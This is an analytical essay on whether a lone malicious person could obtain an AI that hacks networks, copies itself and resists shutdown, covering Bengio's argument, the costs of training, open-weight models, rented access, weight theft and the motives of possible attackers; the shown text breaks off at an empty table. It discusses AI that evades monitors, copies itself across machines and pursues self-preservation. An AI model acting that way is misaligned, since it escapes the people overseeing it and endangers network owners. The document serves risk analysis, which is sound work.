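# Could one malicious person build an AI that takes over computer networks?

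## The argument, its premises and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people normally do by thinking, such as answering questions, writing programs or planning a series of steps. Most of today's capable systems are neural networks, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train a network by running very large amounts of text and other data through it to tune those numbers. The principles of AI are the published knowledge of how to design and train capable systems, not a finished system that somebody could run.

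*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) groups the main sources of catastrophic AI risk into four categories, one of which is malicious use. According to a more specific argument, once the principles of advanced AI are common knowledge, a single person bent on destruction could build or obtain a hostile system that hacks into computer networks, copies itself and cannot be shut down. Anyone who accepts this argument has a strong reason to want tight control over who gets advanced AI, while people who reject it may think such control would be very burdensome and do little good.

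### Bengio's version

The clearest statement of the argument is *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in May 2023. He structures the argument almost like a proof, with two definitions, two hypotheses and three claims, and answers objections as he goes.

Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous AI system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. Autonomous means that it acts in the world with no person checking each action. Because the definition says "could", a system can meet it without ever hurting anyone. He then defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets its own goals, tries to achieve them and can act accordingly. These include the intermediate goals a system forms when it has to work out how to carry out a person's instruction. The case he considers most dangerous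 is an entity whose main goal is to survive and reproduce.

Bengio's first hypothesis is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because the brain is a biological machine. He argues that to reject this, one would have to believe that human thought has a supernatural ingredient or reject computational functionalism, the view that intelligence consists of computations that do not depend on the material carrying them out. His second hypothesis is that a computer with human-level learning ability would generally surpass human intelligence, because it could copy itself onto every computer it had access to, pool what the copies learned, and read the whole internet, while a person takes in information much more slowly. He concedes that evolution gave brains some useful built-in tendencies that machines lack.

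Bengio's first hypothesis is about what is possible, but when he turns to the second, he restates the first as though we already understood the principles behind human-level learning. That doesn't follow, because something can be possible for centuries before anyone works out how to do it. He corrects this later, in claim 3, where he starts counting time only once somebody knows the principles.

Claim 1 is that, given both hypotheses, somebody could build a superintelligent AI (one smarter than humans in every area) that pursues goals autonomously. Engineers can already train goal-directed systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for doing well, so only the superintelligence is missing. Bengio also expects people to set goals in ordinary language, which would let almost anyone give an AI a malicious one.

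Claim 2 is that such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. Bengio gives the example of an AI that is asked to fix climate change and designs a virus to decimate the human population, because its instructions didn't make clear what counted as harm. One can object that harm is possible but not inevitable, and that engineers may yet solve alignment, the problem of making a system's goals match what people intend. Bengio grants this, but replies that nobody has solved alignment so far, and that a slight mismatch could become a large one when the machine is far more powerful than the people around it.

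The argument about a malicious individual barely depends on claim 2. An AI that perfectly obeys a murderer fits the definition of a rogue AI as well as one that misunderstands a climate scientist, and better alignment would only give the murderer a more reliable tool. Bengio writes that even if we knew how to build safe superintelligent systems, it is not clear how to prevent others from building rogue ones as well.

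Claim 3 is that somebody could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as the principles required for superintelligence are known. Bengio acknowledges that "could" again does not mean "will", and he describes several ways such an AI might come about, the simplest being that someone wants to build one.

Bengio describes that person in a passage headed "Genocidal Humans". He argues that the fastest route from a recipe for rogue AI to an actual one is for somebody with the technical skills and the means to build it deliberately, with the destruction of all or part of humanity as an explicit goal. Such people are somewhat rare at present, and an individual generally has no means of causing a catastrophe. A publicly available recipe would change the latter, especially if many people could get the code and hardware. Bengio contrasts this with the nuclear bomb, which takes huge amounts of capital and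 expertise to build and destroys one city or region at a time. In his June 2023 follow-up, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he adds that the barriers to hacking computers are lower than those around nuclear material and harder to enforce, since anybody can download software without a licence.

The comparison with a nuclear bomb is persuasive about access but weaker about effects. People know what a nuclear bomb does, whereas the harm from a hostile AI depends on abilities that no system yet had, as Bengio himself wrote in 2023.

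### What "the principles are understood" can mean

Bengio's essay slides between principles, a recipe and ready-made models, and these leave very different amounts of work for one person to do.

Suppose first that only the science is public, so that papers and textbooks explain how capable systems work in general. Claim 3 requires no more than this. Someone who has read it all still needs training data, hardware and money, and must make many practical decisions that papers tend to leave out. Bengio puts the power draw of the 10,000-chip clusters that trained the leading models of 2023 at around a million watts, against about 12 for a human brain. He uses the figure to show the resources available to machines, but a lone builder working at that scale would have to pay for the electricity.

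A full recipe is a set of instructions complete enough that a competent person with the means could produce the system. In the FAQ, Bengio lists the code, the network's parameters and the important engineering tricks as separate things that developers might decline to share. A public recipe would contain the code and the tricks, which would spare an attacker the research but not pay for the hardware. How big an obstacle that leaves depends on what training costs at the time. The builder in the "Genocidal Humans" passage, however, already has "the appropriate technical skills and means".

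The argument is strongest when a model's weights are public. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model (Bengio calls them parameters), and anyone who has them can run a copy. An open-weight model is one that anyone may download and run on their own hardware. An attacker then doesn't have to discover or train anything, but does need a computer powerful enough to run the model, some skill in directing it, and a goal. Bengio expected that any hacker would soon be able to add their own general instructions to an open-source model, for purposes ranging from petty enrichment to genocide, though he added that the models of 2023 were not intelligent enough for genocide.

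A reader can therefore accept claim 3 and still deny that one person could act on it. If only the science is public, it follows that some well-funded organisation could build a rogue AI. If the weights are public, individuals could too, but only one as capable as the models people can download. Companies usually give the public access to frontier models, the most capable at a given date, only as a service.

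A model on its own only turns one piece of text into another. To act, it needs a harness, which is ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take many actions in a row towards a goal. Bengio thinks the step from model to agent is easy. Even if researchers built a system with no goals, one that only answered questions truthfully, somebody could write a program that kept asking it how to reach a goal and carried out the answers, as Auto-GPT did with ChatGPT. He therefore thinks that knowing how to build a safe and useful AI is not enough, and that people also have to refrain from turning it into an agent.

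### Putting numbers on it

Bengio invites his readers to attach probabilities to four statements, each on the assumption that society makes no relevant change to its regulation:

- A: within ten years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company could afford. (Superhuman means that it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks.)
- B: given A, at least one person somewhere will deliberately give such an AI a goal that would mean catastrophe if the AI reached it.
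- C: given A, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of self-preservation.
- D: given A, and then B or C, existing defences will protect us from catastrophe.

Writing PA, PB, PC and PD for the four probabilities, he approximates the risk of a catastrophic outcome as

PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

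The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. In it, (1 − PB) is the chance that nobody gives a catastrophic order, and (1 − PC) is the chance that nobody creates a dangerously misaligned system. Their product is the chance that neither B nor C happens. The last factor is the chance that the defences fail.

If PA = 0.5, PB = 0.9, PC = 0.5 and PD = 0.8, the chance that neither B nor C happens is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the chance that at least one happens is 0.95. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.095, or 9.5%. Setting PC to zero leaves only the malicious case and gives 9%, so with these inputs deliberate misuse accounts for nearly all of the risk.

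Multiplying (1 − PB) by (1 − PC) is correct only if B and C are independent, and they probably are not. If powerful systems are cheap and easy to direct, malicious and careless uses both become more likely. The error is small here, however, because with PB at 0.9, the chance of B or C must be between 0.9 and 1 however the two are related, which keeps the result between 9% and 10%.

PD matters far more. Cut PB from 0.9 to 0.1, which amounts to supposing that hardly anyone would ever give such an order, and the result falls only from 9.5% to 5.5%. Raise PD from 0.8 to 0.98 and it falls to just under 1%. Two people who agree about the technology and about human nature can still differ tenfold because one of them trusts defenders more. And PD is hard to judge, because it has to cover every attempt anybody makes. If ten people try and each attempt has an independent chance of success, defenders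 must stop each one with a probability of nearly 98% to reach 0.8 overall. (Real attempts would not be independent, since defenders learn from the early ones.)

Bengio recommends averaging the product over a range of expert opinion, which can give a different result from averaging the inputs first and then multiplying. If one expert puts PA at 0.9 and PD at 0.5, another puts them at 0.1 and 0.99, and both put the middle factor at 0.95, the average of their two results is about 21%. Averaging their inputs first gives about 12%, because it ignores that the expert who expects the technology soon also trusts the defences less.

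The formula also doesn't fully fit a lone attacker. Statement A concerns a cost that a midsize company could afford, which is often far more than one person could. The formula also leaves out the chance that an individual gets hold of such a system. On the other hand, taking over computer networks is easier than causing the catastrophes Bengio has in mind, and he notes that an AI need not be supremely intelligent or fully general to become a major threat.

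### Earlier versions and their critics

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a general form of the argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), before the systems it now concerns existed. The nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century had required rare materials, protected information or large facilities. Joy thought that using genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require none of these, only knowledge. He coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and warned of the power it would give "extreme individuals". He saw self-replication as a further danger because one robot could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

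Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networking, but he left computer networks out of his warning. He wrote that replication on a network could be a nuisance, but at worst it disabled a machine or took down a network or a service. He was alarmed by self-replication that did damage in the physical world. His distinction is still useful because it separates the question of whether a hostile program could take over many machines from the question of how serious the consequences would be, which people tend to treat as one.

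Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, expressed the worry about individuals in a joke known as Moore's Law of Mad Science. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* quotes it as saying that the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The name plays on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Nobody has measured any such decline in the IQ required, but at that pace a threshold of 145 would fall to 130 in 22.5 years, and on the usual bell curve about 17 times as many people score above 130 as above 145. The joke leaves out obstacles other than intelligence, such as lack of money, equipment or patience, and it ignores whether anyone would want to destroy the world. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) observed that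 not many people would, since even villains need a world in which to enjoy their profits. He expected that anyone who did destroy it would probably be surprised to have done so.

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorts dangerous systems by when they become dangerous (before or after release) and by the cause, which may be somebody's intent, a mistake, the environment or the system's own development. He considers deliberately malevolent AI the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, because its designer can include every other kind of fault on purpose. The objection that the dangers of AI are mere side effects of bad engineering does not apply to a system designed to be dangerous. Yampolskiy's argument establishes that the worst deliberate case is at least as bad as the worst accident. It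 leaves open whether anyone who wanted such a system could make one, and a malicious person working alone may well be a poor engineer.

Yampolskiy addressed that too, since he expected off-the-shelf AI software with a "just add goals" architecture, which would let people use a finished product for harm without designing anything. He was describing the case of publicly released model weights, years before highly capable models were available for download. He also partly answered Joy by pointing out that software already controlled stock trading, nuclear power plants and traffic lights, so a hostile program on a network could affect a good deal of the physical world.

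Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, argued that computer security benefits when researchers publish attacks alongside defences, and that AI safety research should do the same for malevolent AI. They withheld design details that would help wrongdoers and were neither obvious nor quick to fix. They worried most about closed, proprietary software, because a group with bad intentions could work on it unseen. But they also accepted that distributing AI source code widely would let people without much technical sophistication turn a safe product into a malevolent one. They reasoned that more people can repair code when more people see it, but that criminals often find new flaws despite great defensive efforts, and they reached no solution.

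Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, dismissed their paper in June 2016. Its writer thought it "a little early to be worried" and saw no sign of the kind of AI that could do what the paper warned of. That was a reasonable judgement of the technology of 2016, but an objection about timing holds only until the technology improves. He also argued that a virus has no purposes of its own and spreads only because somebody programmed it to. This counts against stories in which machines spontaneously turn on their makers, but not against the case of a lone attacker, who would supply the purpose.

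### Taking over a network, in plain words

Breaking into a computer starts with a vulnerability, a flaw or misconfiguration that lets an outsider do what the computer's owner did not permit. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Most known vulnerabilities have a fix, but it protects only the machines whose owners have installed it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix because the software's maker does not yet know about it.

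A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another, typically by using an exploit on each new machine it finds. A botnet is a network of hijacked machines controlled by someone other than their owners. Criminals often use a worm to build a botnet, then send commands to the infected machines.

The lone-attacker argument adds an agent that would choose its own targets, find or adapt exploits and perhaps copy its own weights to new machines, so that it no longer depended on the person who launched it. Copying the weights is hard because a capable model is a very large set of numbers that runs well only on powerful hardware, whereas an ordinary worm is small and runs on almost any machine of the right type. An AI that commands a million hijacked home computers from one server also poses a different problem from an AI that runs on all of them, because defenders can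 look for the server.

### The links of the chain

For one malicious person to cause a lasting takeover of computer networks, several conditions must all be true. If there were seven, each independent and 90% likely, they would all be true slightly less than half the time. But a long list of conditions doesn't by itself make a takeover unlikely, because many people may try, and one advance in AI can make several of the conditions more likely at once.

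1. One person can get hold of a capable enough system, by training it, downloading it, stealing it or misusing a company's service.
2. Somebody who can do this also wants to, and carries it through.
3. The system gives that person enough uplift in hacking, meaning enough added ability over the tools they had before, to break into machines on a large scale.
4. The system spreads from machine to machine and finds hardware on which it can keep running.
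5. Confinement fails or never existed. Confinement means keeping an AI inside a computing environment from which it cannot reach other machines. Whoever launched the system, and whoever supplied the model, must also be unable or unwilling to stop it.
6. Defenders do not repair, detect and remove faster than the system spreads. Much here turns on the offence–defence balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more at a given cost to each.
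7. Governments and companies have not already cut off the knowledge, the models or the computing power that the attempt would require.

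## How one person could come by such a system

A malicious person could train a model, download one, rent access to one or steal one. Bengio focuses on training, because he starts from a public recipe and asks how long someone would take to follow it. Training is by far the most expensive way to get a capable model.

### What it takes to train a model

Developers measure the computation in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual multiplications and additions a computer performs while it adjusts a network's weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as speculative. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an open-weight model.

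The last two columns below are rough estimates. They assume that a data-centre chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, so a dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip rental for the final run | Time on a single chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $8 million | 460 years |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $29 million | 1,700 years |
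| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $92 million | 5,200 years |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $690 million | 40,000 years |

A different rental price would change every dollar figure in proportion. OpenAI must have paid more for GPT-4 than the figure given here, since it trained on older chips. The figures also leave out salaries, data and the experiments that come before a final run. A rich individual could afford the cheapest run in the table, but would need about a thousand chips for five or six months, the electricity to run them, and people who know how to keep them working together.

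Data is easy to overlook because papers describe how to train on it but don't supply it. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, better data may account for most of the recent gains in training efficiency. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter their text heavily, tailor it to the tasks they care about, and have other models write much of it. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data.

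### How far published principles carry a newcomer

An American weapons laboratory once tested nearly the same question with nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified literature alone. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the laboratory kept the physicists away from its weapon designers. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression gave them a hint. By December 1966, after about three person-years of work, Dobson and Selden had finished a design for a plutonium bomb. The project became known as the Nth Country Experiment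 because the laboratory wanted to know how easily another country could get the bomb.

The historian Wellerstein (2012) argues in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the experiment falls far short of proving that nuclear weapons hold no secrets, though people often cite it as proof. Censors removed most of the laboratory's evaluation from the public report. In what remains, two reviewers write that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with two of the designers' numbers and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. When Wellerstein wrote, the best evidence of success was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that a senior researcher had told him the bomb would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". According to the Nuclear Museum, the stunned reactions of civilian officials and the lack of surprise among scientists in their audiences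 also encouraged Dobson and Selden.

Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 offer some evidence that the design would have worked. James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report on the project, told briefing audiences that the experiment had been a success, and a State Department announcement called the design workable. Neither document explains why, and nobody built the bomb. The three newcomers probably produced a credible design with an uncertain yield.

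Even a perfect design would have left the physicists a long way from a weapon, because they had assumed that their imaginary country owned explosives plants, workshops and a reactor. According to the report, the reactor and the plants for processing uranium and plutonium would cost $60 million in the money of the time, and running them, including several hundred staff, would cost about $10 million a year. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have designed the bomb, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The experiment concerned a small state, but when journalists later asked Selden about terrorists, he thought a group could succeed if it was "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources".

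Turning a design into a working device depends partly on tacit knowledge, which the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define as knowledge that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argue that bomb-making relies so heavily on tacit knowledge that, if every designer retired without training a successor, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb. In an article for The Independent, they wrote that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, where the first atomic bombs were designed, because the work would be too easy. But Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

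Knowledge of any kind is also only one of the things needed to build a nuclear weapon. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists enriched uranium or plutonium, specialists in several fields, computing power, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a large construction project. To build an AI, a newcomer would need chips and data instead of uranium or plutonium, and engineers with practical experience of large training runs.

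The analogy with designing a bomb is weaker than it looks in two ways, and both favour the attacker. Someone learning to train models can practise on small ones for a few dollars, while a bomb designer has no cheap way to test a bomb. This helps only up to a point, because small models don't reveal every problem that turns up in large ones. The larger difference is that a trained model is a computer file, which can be copied. The tacit knowledge needed to produce the weights is a serious obstacle to training a model, but someone who downloads the weights can use them with hardly any of it. Someone who copies a bomb's blueprints still needs the skill to build the bomb.

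### How quickly training gets cheaper

High training costs would protect the world only until they fell. Suppose a sufficiently dangerous model costs $100 million to train today and one person can spend $10,000. The cost would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 before that person could afford it. If it falls r-fold every year, this takes ln(10,000) / ln(r) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

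The older estimates put r at about three. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects several of them. Epoch found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed a fourfold improvement a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold one from the falling prices of open models. These figures cover only better methods. Chips also improve, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. With both gains, the cost of a given performance falls about 3.9-fold a year.

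Two analyses from December 2025 arrived at higher rates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They then assumed that a model's score C depends on its training compute F as

C = k log F + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A rise of that size lets a developer reach the same score with exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, times less compute. The weak point is k, which they could estimate from only twelve models in three families, all made by Meta. Depending on the family, the yearly saving ranged from nothing at all to 50-fold.

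The other analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), came from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For a series of capability levels, the researcher noted the smallest amount of compute that had reached each level by each date, then fitted a line to the results. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year at the median and nearly 60-fold a year in a weighted average. The researcher's best guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

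Results for single levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and a critic in the discussion beneath *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought this spread suggested the method was unreliable. The critic suspected that a few wastefully trained models, such as Grok 3, had produced the high numbers. The researcher removed them and still got a median of 16, so the critic dropped that objection but kept others. Newer developers may train with the tests in mind, which would inflate their scores. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computing from training to use. Even so, the critic agreed that threefold was too low and offered a forecast that amounted to about 13-fold over the next year, close to the researcher's median.

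Epoch's essay on the drivers of progress gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though its writer admits that his guess could easily change. Ho and Denain work at Epoch, and the MIRI analysis uses Epoch's compute estimates, so these figures are less independent than they look.

| Yearly fall in compute | Who gives it | Years to a 10,000-fold fall | Years if chips also improve 1.3-fold |
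|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | older estimates | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 2.2 | 2.1 |

At any of these rates, a private person could train a model as capable as today's $100 million models within about a decade. But the table's estimates assume that the cost keeps falling at the same rate until it is 10,000 times lower, and the fastest rates come from models released between 2023 and 2025. The estimates also include only compute, as though data and expertise became cheaper at the same pace.

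A newcomer might also get less than the full saving, because improvements may save less compute at small scales. Epoch's essay compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If other improvements work the same way, much of the measured progress goes to developers with very large budgets, and someone with $10,000 would gain less than the averages suggest. The evidence comes from small experiments, extrapolated a long way to the size of real models.

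Much of the rest may come from distillation, which means training a new model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch describes an early case in which DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from with about 3% of the compute. Distillation is therefore very useful to someone who wants a cheap model, but it requires access to a finished model, and anyone with that access already has more than the published principles alone would give them.

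All of the rates above measure what the MIRI researcher calls catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls after somebody has first reached it. Meanwhile, the compute used for the most capable model of the day has been rising. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took more than 20 times as much compute as GPT-4 had two years earlier. Catch-up rates also depend heavily on which model one starts from. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number, Kimi K2.5 scores 148, GPT-5 150 and Grok 4 147. Kimi K2.5 therefore roughly matched GPT-5 within six months on about an eleventh of the compute, and Grok 4 within seven months on about an eighty-sixth. The two fractions differ mostly because xAI used so much compute for Grok 4.

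A person who waited five years to train a 2026-level model at home would have a model five years out of date. It could still be dangerous if the harm required a fixed level of skill, but a hacker would face defenders who will have newer models. Almost nobody would need to wait, though, because companies already give capable models away.

### Downloading a model

Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI measured an average of three months and 7 points (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

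*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 tests, measured how long an open model took to reach each score that a closed model had already reached. The lag was four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily see. It had also been growing since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The lag is probably shorter on public tests because some developers of open models prepare for them, intentionally or not. If so, the lag on real work could be even longer than on private tests. However, the measured lag may be too long for two reasons. Testers sometimes run open models through outside hosts that slightly worsen their performance, and a few of the closed companies have had some access to supposedly private questions.

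The lag in hacking matters most for this argument. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. This lag falls between the public and private figures for general ability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysts' newsletter, thought that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its revenue. They wrote that nobody, by contrast, had used R1 for economically valuable work.

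These lags measure how old the best closed model was when an open one caught up, so they leave out any score that no open model has reached yet. A new frontier ability could therefore take longer than four or even ten months to reach the public, and might never do so if developers stopped releasing weights. On present trends, though, an individual has to wait months for a frontier ability to appear in a free download, compared with years before they could afford to train a model that has it.

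Running a downloaded model takes much less computing power than training it. The computer has to hold the weights in fast memory, and each weight takes up one byte, or half a byte with stronger compression. The largest open-weight models have around a trillion weights, which compress to about 500 gigabytes. A server with eight data-centre chips of 80 gigabytes each can hold them. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, but at the $2 per chip an hour assumed earlier, renting one would cost $16 an hour, or about $11,500 a month. A mid-sized model such as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion weights, needs roughly 120 gigabytes when compressed and would fit on two of those chips.

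One powerful gaming graphics card can run a model of about 27 billion weights, but the assistant would be noticeably weaker. A programmer who commented on the 17-test analysis uses a model of that size for dull coding jobs and finds it needs close supervision, which would be a handicap in a system meant to act alone. Still smaller models run on ordinary household devices, which affects whether an AI could spread from machine to machine.

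The running costs of a serious attempt would still be modest. The MIRI analysis mentions a study in which language models developed working exploits for about $24 each, and concludes that a model's capabilities limit a malicious person more than the price of running it does. This seems right for one target at a time, but running thousands of copies of a large model at once would again cost millions.

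A model's built-in refusals cannot restrain someone who has its weights. Bengio said in a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that it was impossible to prevent bad actors from using open-weight models. He also acknowledged that these models speed up research, including his own group's work on safety, and keep power from being concentrated in a few hands.

### Renting access

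Renting access to a model gives a lone attacker the most capability per dollar. A monthly subscription or a pay-as-you-go account provides better models than anyone can download, with no hardware to buy. The MIRI analysis cites Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the price of a given level of test performance has dropped five- to tenfold a year.

This exposes the attacker, because every request passes through the company's computers. The company can train the model to refuse, scan requests for signs of an attack, keep records for the police and close the account. These measures are far from perfect. Bengio pointed out in his 2023 essay that users had found ways round ChatGPT's restrictions within a few months. In the 2025 talk, he said that closed systems already had monitors, but that these were weak compared with the models they monitored. Monitoring is especially difficult in cybersecurity,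 because a professional who tests a company's defences with permission asks for much the same help as an attacker would.

Even slow monitoring matters here, because the argument describes a system that nobody can shut down, and a rented model stops working for an attacker as soon as the company closes the account. The attacker could do a lot of damage first or use somebody else's account, and criminals have run attacks on hijacked AI services. But once the account is closed, the software left on other people's machines would be ordinary malware unless it could reach another model.

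Renting chips to run a downloaded model falls in between. The owner of the chips can switch them off, but sees less of what the customer is doing than a company that runs the model itself.

### Stealing the weights

An attacker who stole a frontier model's weights would have the best available model, with no company monitoring its use. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte. An ordinary fast office connection can transfer that in a few hours, so size alone would not prevent the theft, though a transfer that large might well set off an alarm.

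In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. This is the best-known leak so far, and it involved no break-in. It shows how quickly weights can leak once many people have a copy, but not how hard they would be to steal from companies that keep them on their own servers and give customers only the model's answers. Outsiders have little evidence about how secure those servers are.

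Theft makes little sense for a lone outsider, because anyone able to steal the model weights from a leading AI company is already a formidable hacker and needs the AI less than most people do. An employee with access is a more plausible thief. So is a foreign intelligence service, although that would not be one person acting alone. The thief would also gain fairly little over someone who waited for a comparable open model. If open models trail by four to ten months, stolen weights provide a lead of about that length, and the thief would still have to find hardware to run them on.

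If a state or a dishonest employee stole the weights and published them, that one theft could make them available to everyone, including people who could never have stolen them.

### Obtaining a system that others built

The most realistic option for one person today is to download an open-weight model and rent hardware to run it. This takes some technical skill and a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a month, depending on the model's size and how many hours it runs. Renting a frontier model gives better results, but only as long as the provider doesn't notice the misuse.

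This changes Bengio's argument more than it refutes it. Very few individuals have the means to follow a public recipe, but a malicious person could instead use a model that a company has published for ordinary commercial reasons.

Statement A in his formula concerns only what a midsize company could afford, but if even one such company released its weights, every individual with a suitable server could run the system too. Falling training costs matter here mainly because they increase the number of companies that could train such a system and release it. If costs fall six-fold a year, a run that costs $8 million today would cost about $1.3 million next year and $220,000 the year after, which a small start-up or a university department could pay.

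An attacker who relies on a downloaded model is also limited by how capable a model developers have chosen to publish. Its developer designed it to be useful, so it lacks the built-in malice that Yampolskiy feared most. The timing of the danger therefore depends more on when somebody releases a model that is good enough at hacking than on when the principles of AI become common knowledge. This means that rules on releasing weights and selling chips control the danger more directly than secrecy about the science does.

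## Who would try, and how often

An attacker would have to want a catastrophe, as well as be able to download a capable model and rent a server for it. Bengio expects that somebody will want one, because the usual causes of human violence are not going away. He lists anger (often a response to injustice), hatred that may come from racism, conspiracy theories or religious cults, sociopathy, and psychological instability or psychotic episodes. In the FAQ, he adds that people have committed genocides and started wars that killed much of their own side. He argues that even if most people are decent, a few with violent or misguided intentions are enough to create the danger.

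These are causes of violence in general. Most violent people want to hurt particular people, and rulers who ordered genocides wanted their own nation to survive. The list is good evidence that some people will misuse AI, but much weaker evidence that anyone would use it to attack everyone.

### People who would destroy the world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "the apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He imagines a world with different physics, where anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. One bomber could not end civilisation alone, since he would have to get hundreds of bombs into hundreds of cities without getting caught. But Bostrom thinks civilisation would still fall, because hundreds of people would each destroy at least one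 city. He lists their possible motives: ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusions or mental illness, and curiosity about what would happen.

Bostrom argues that the danger depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years. A self-copying AI that nobody could remove would be like the pathogen, because one launch would be enough to do lasting damage. If defenders could remove it within weeks, it would be more like the small bomb, and lasting damage would take many attackers.

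Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes on human extinction, asked what kinds of people would press a "doomsday button" if everyone had one. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) argues that anyone who wanted extinction would have to want everyone else dead and be willing to die too. This rules out almost all states and political terrorists. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) points out that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity. Some sects have killed themselves and others have wanted to destroy the world, but Torres found no notable group that wanted both.

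The table lists the types of people that Torres describes in the two articles. It leaves out a fifth type in *Agential Risks*, superintelligent AI. The last column is a judgement about this kind of attack, which Torres does not discuss.

| Type | Example | Aim | Would a takeover of computer networks serve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
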